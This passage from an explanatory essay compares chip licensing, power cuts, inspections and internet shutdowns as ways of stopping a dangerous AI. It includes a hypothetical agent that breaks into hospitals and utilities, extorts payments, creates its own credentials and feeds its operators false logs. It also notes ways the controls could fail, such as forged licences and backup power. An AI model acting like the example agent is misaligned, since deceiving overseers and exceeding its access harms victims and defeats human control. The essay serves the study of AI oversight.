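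They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that people can identify. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a leading model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it labels as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself and gives the firm false logs. The original model's developer can't intervene because it controls neither the firm's version nor the machines running it.

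If the firm's chips were licensed, the authoriser could stop them without the cooperation of the developer, the firm or the landlord, and the other tenants could keep working. But the authoriser would first have to learn that something was wrong, and if it relied on the firm's reports, it too would believe the false logs.

Deliberately cutting grid power to many data centres at once could also disrupt supply to other customers, while backup power keeps the AI running. Da Costa's *What Happens To The Power Grid* describes how 60 data centres in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid at once in July 2024. They had been using 1,500 megawatts, enough for more than a million homes, and the grid's operators had to take emergency action to rebalance supply. ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes another event, in which a power line outside Washington went down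 and data centres switched to backup. The grid lost 3,100 megawatts of demand in about 30 seconds, and lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago.

Licences might create a similar problem if they all expired at once, because a halted accelerator draws much less power than a busy one. The authoriser could avoid this by spreading the expiry times over several hours.

Cutting the grid connection will matter less as companies build their own power supplies. According to ZURB, Meta is funding at least a dozen gas plants. To black out a data centre that makes its own electricity, officials would have to shut down its power plant or cut off the plant's fuel.

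### Starting again

After an ordinary blackout, machines can restart as soon as the power returns, and software may resume their jobs from the last saved point. Anyone who wants to keep an AI off by cutting its power has to keep the power off.

In Petrie's design, losing power resets a licensed chip's usage allowance to zero, so after a blackout the chip can't be used until the authoriser issues a new licence. An authoriser that regrets granting a three-day licence therefore doesn't have to wait for it to run out. It can have somebody briefly interrupt the power, which wipes out the remaining allowance. Power can then return immediately to the cooling, the lights and the other tenants. The interruption has to reach the chip, because backup power that keeps a chip running also preserves its allowance.

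Accidental blackouts would also be more trouble for the same reason. If a data centre had 100,000 licensed chips with 10,000 security blocks each, it would need a billion new licences before it could fully resume work. One computer signing 10,000 licences a second would take nearly 28 hours to issue them, and a hundred such computers would take about 17 minutes. The authoriser would need to keep that capacity ready for blackouts caused by storms and equipment failures.

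Repeated power losses would also use up some of the alternative blocks that Petrie describes. One kind counts its licences by writing a digit it can't erase for each one. Petrie suggests 2,000 digits, enough for a daily licence for five years and about 175 extra restarts. Another kind holds 10,000 secret digits, and each licence can reveal 50 of them to an eavesdropper. Petrie assumes monthly licences and few restarts, or about 100 licences in five years. Those could reveal half the secret, and an attacker limited to one guess a second would then need about a year to forge a licence. In the worst case, twice as many licences would reveal the whole secret.

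### What is left behind

A power cut and a licence lapse both leave the stored weights and any saved progress intact, and neither affects copies elsewhere. But a power cut also clears the server's working memory, including evidence that investigators may want. A licence lapse stops only the accelerators. The ordinary processors that run the agent's tools keep going, so investigators can still read the logs, but a script that the agent started earlier also keeps running.

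Neither method reverses what an agent has already done. In the cyber firm example, the credentials the agent created would still work after its machines stopped, and anyone with a record of them could use them.

An abrupt stop can also leave outside systems half-changed. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 patient records from a hospital's old database to a new one, deleting each original as it goes, and is stopped after 6,000. Neither database is complete, so a doctor who checks only one may think a patient has no record. A request to stop would let a cooperative agent finish or reverse the move first. This is a good reason to try a request before forcing a stop, unless the agent is the source of the danger.

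### Proving that the machines are off

One clear advantage of a power cut is that an outsider can check it. *The Closing Window* considers what rival states could do if they did not trust the technology for monitoring each other's chips. As a last resort, they could power the chips off or disconnect them, and let foreign inspectors confirm it. This would be expensive, because the states would also lose the economic benefits of running the AI they already had.

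Such inspections need little new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count the chips and set up cameras that would show if any were removed. The obstacle is that governments would have to grant them physical access. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell from power consumption what work a chip was doing if a state wanted to hide it. Checking that a chip has no power, and so is doing no work, is much easier.

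The inspectors' proof covers only the sites they know about. Scher and Thiergart warn that secret data centres may be hard to detect, and would rather track chips from the factory onwards. Colgan and colleagues add that sites that could run a dangerous AI are smaller, more numerous and less visible than sites that could produce one.

The authoriser knows which licences it has signed, so it can work out remotely when a busy chip should have stopped, but it can't see whether the lock worked. Inspectors could test a sample of chips by withholding their licences and checking whether they stopped, but they would learn less about chips that an owner had kept from them and perhaps altered.

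### When the AI could be anywhere

Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about a catastrophically dangerous AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer leaves out power cuts to data centres because they are too local, and considers three options that could have global reach.

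The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its peak, the field would reach 50,000 volts per metre and induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components. But a metal-clad building with no windows reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may offer similar protection.

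Each detonation would also produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The detonations would have to happen at intervals, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that the next one depends on. Other nuclear powers might mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

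An electromagnetic pulse could well do more damage to power lines than to well-shielded computers. It might then cause an enormous power cut, which would hurt people badly while data centres with working generators kept running. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and that authorities who knew where the AI was would probably do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region.

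Another option is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. Some would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needs, while others would search for it and delete it. Nobody has built such tools for this purpose, and Vermeer warns that people could lose control of them too.

The remaining option is to shut down the internet, to keep the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

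- **Withdraw the routes.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network companies withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes of its own.
- **Disable the address book.** Thirteen root servers underpin the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. Other computers hold copies of the information, so most lookups would go on working for about a day. An AI that had stored the numerical addresses would not need the lookups.
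- **Break the physical links.** There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

Any of these would disrupt finance, traffic control, public safety and industry. A shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

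If chip licensing were widespread, an internet shutdown would also stop licensed chips over the following days, as their allowances ran out and their owners could not reach the authoriser. The rogue AI and the people fighting it would both lose much of the computing power available to them, though chips without locks would keep running. The authoriser could then choose which sites to keep in operation, with the satellite links and hand-carried storage devices that Petrie suggests for ordinary outages.
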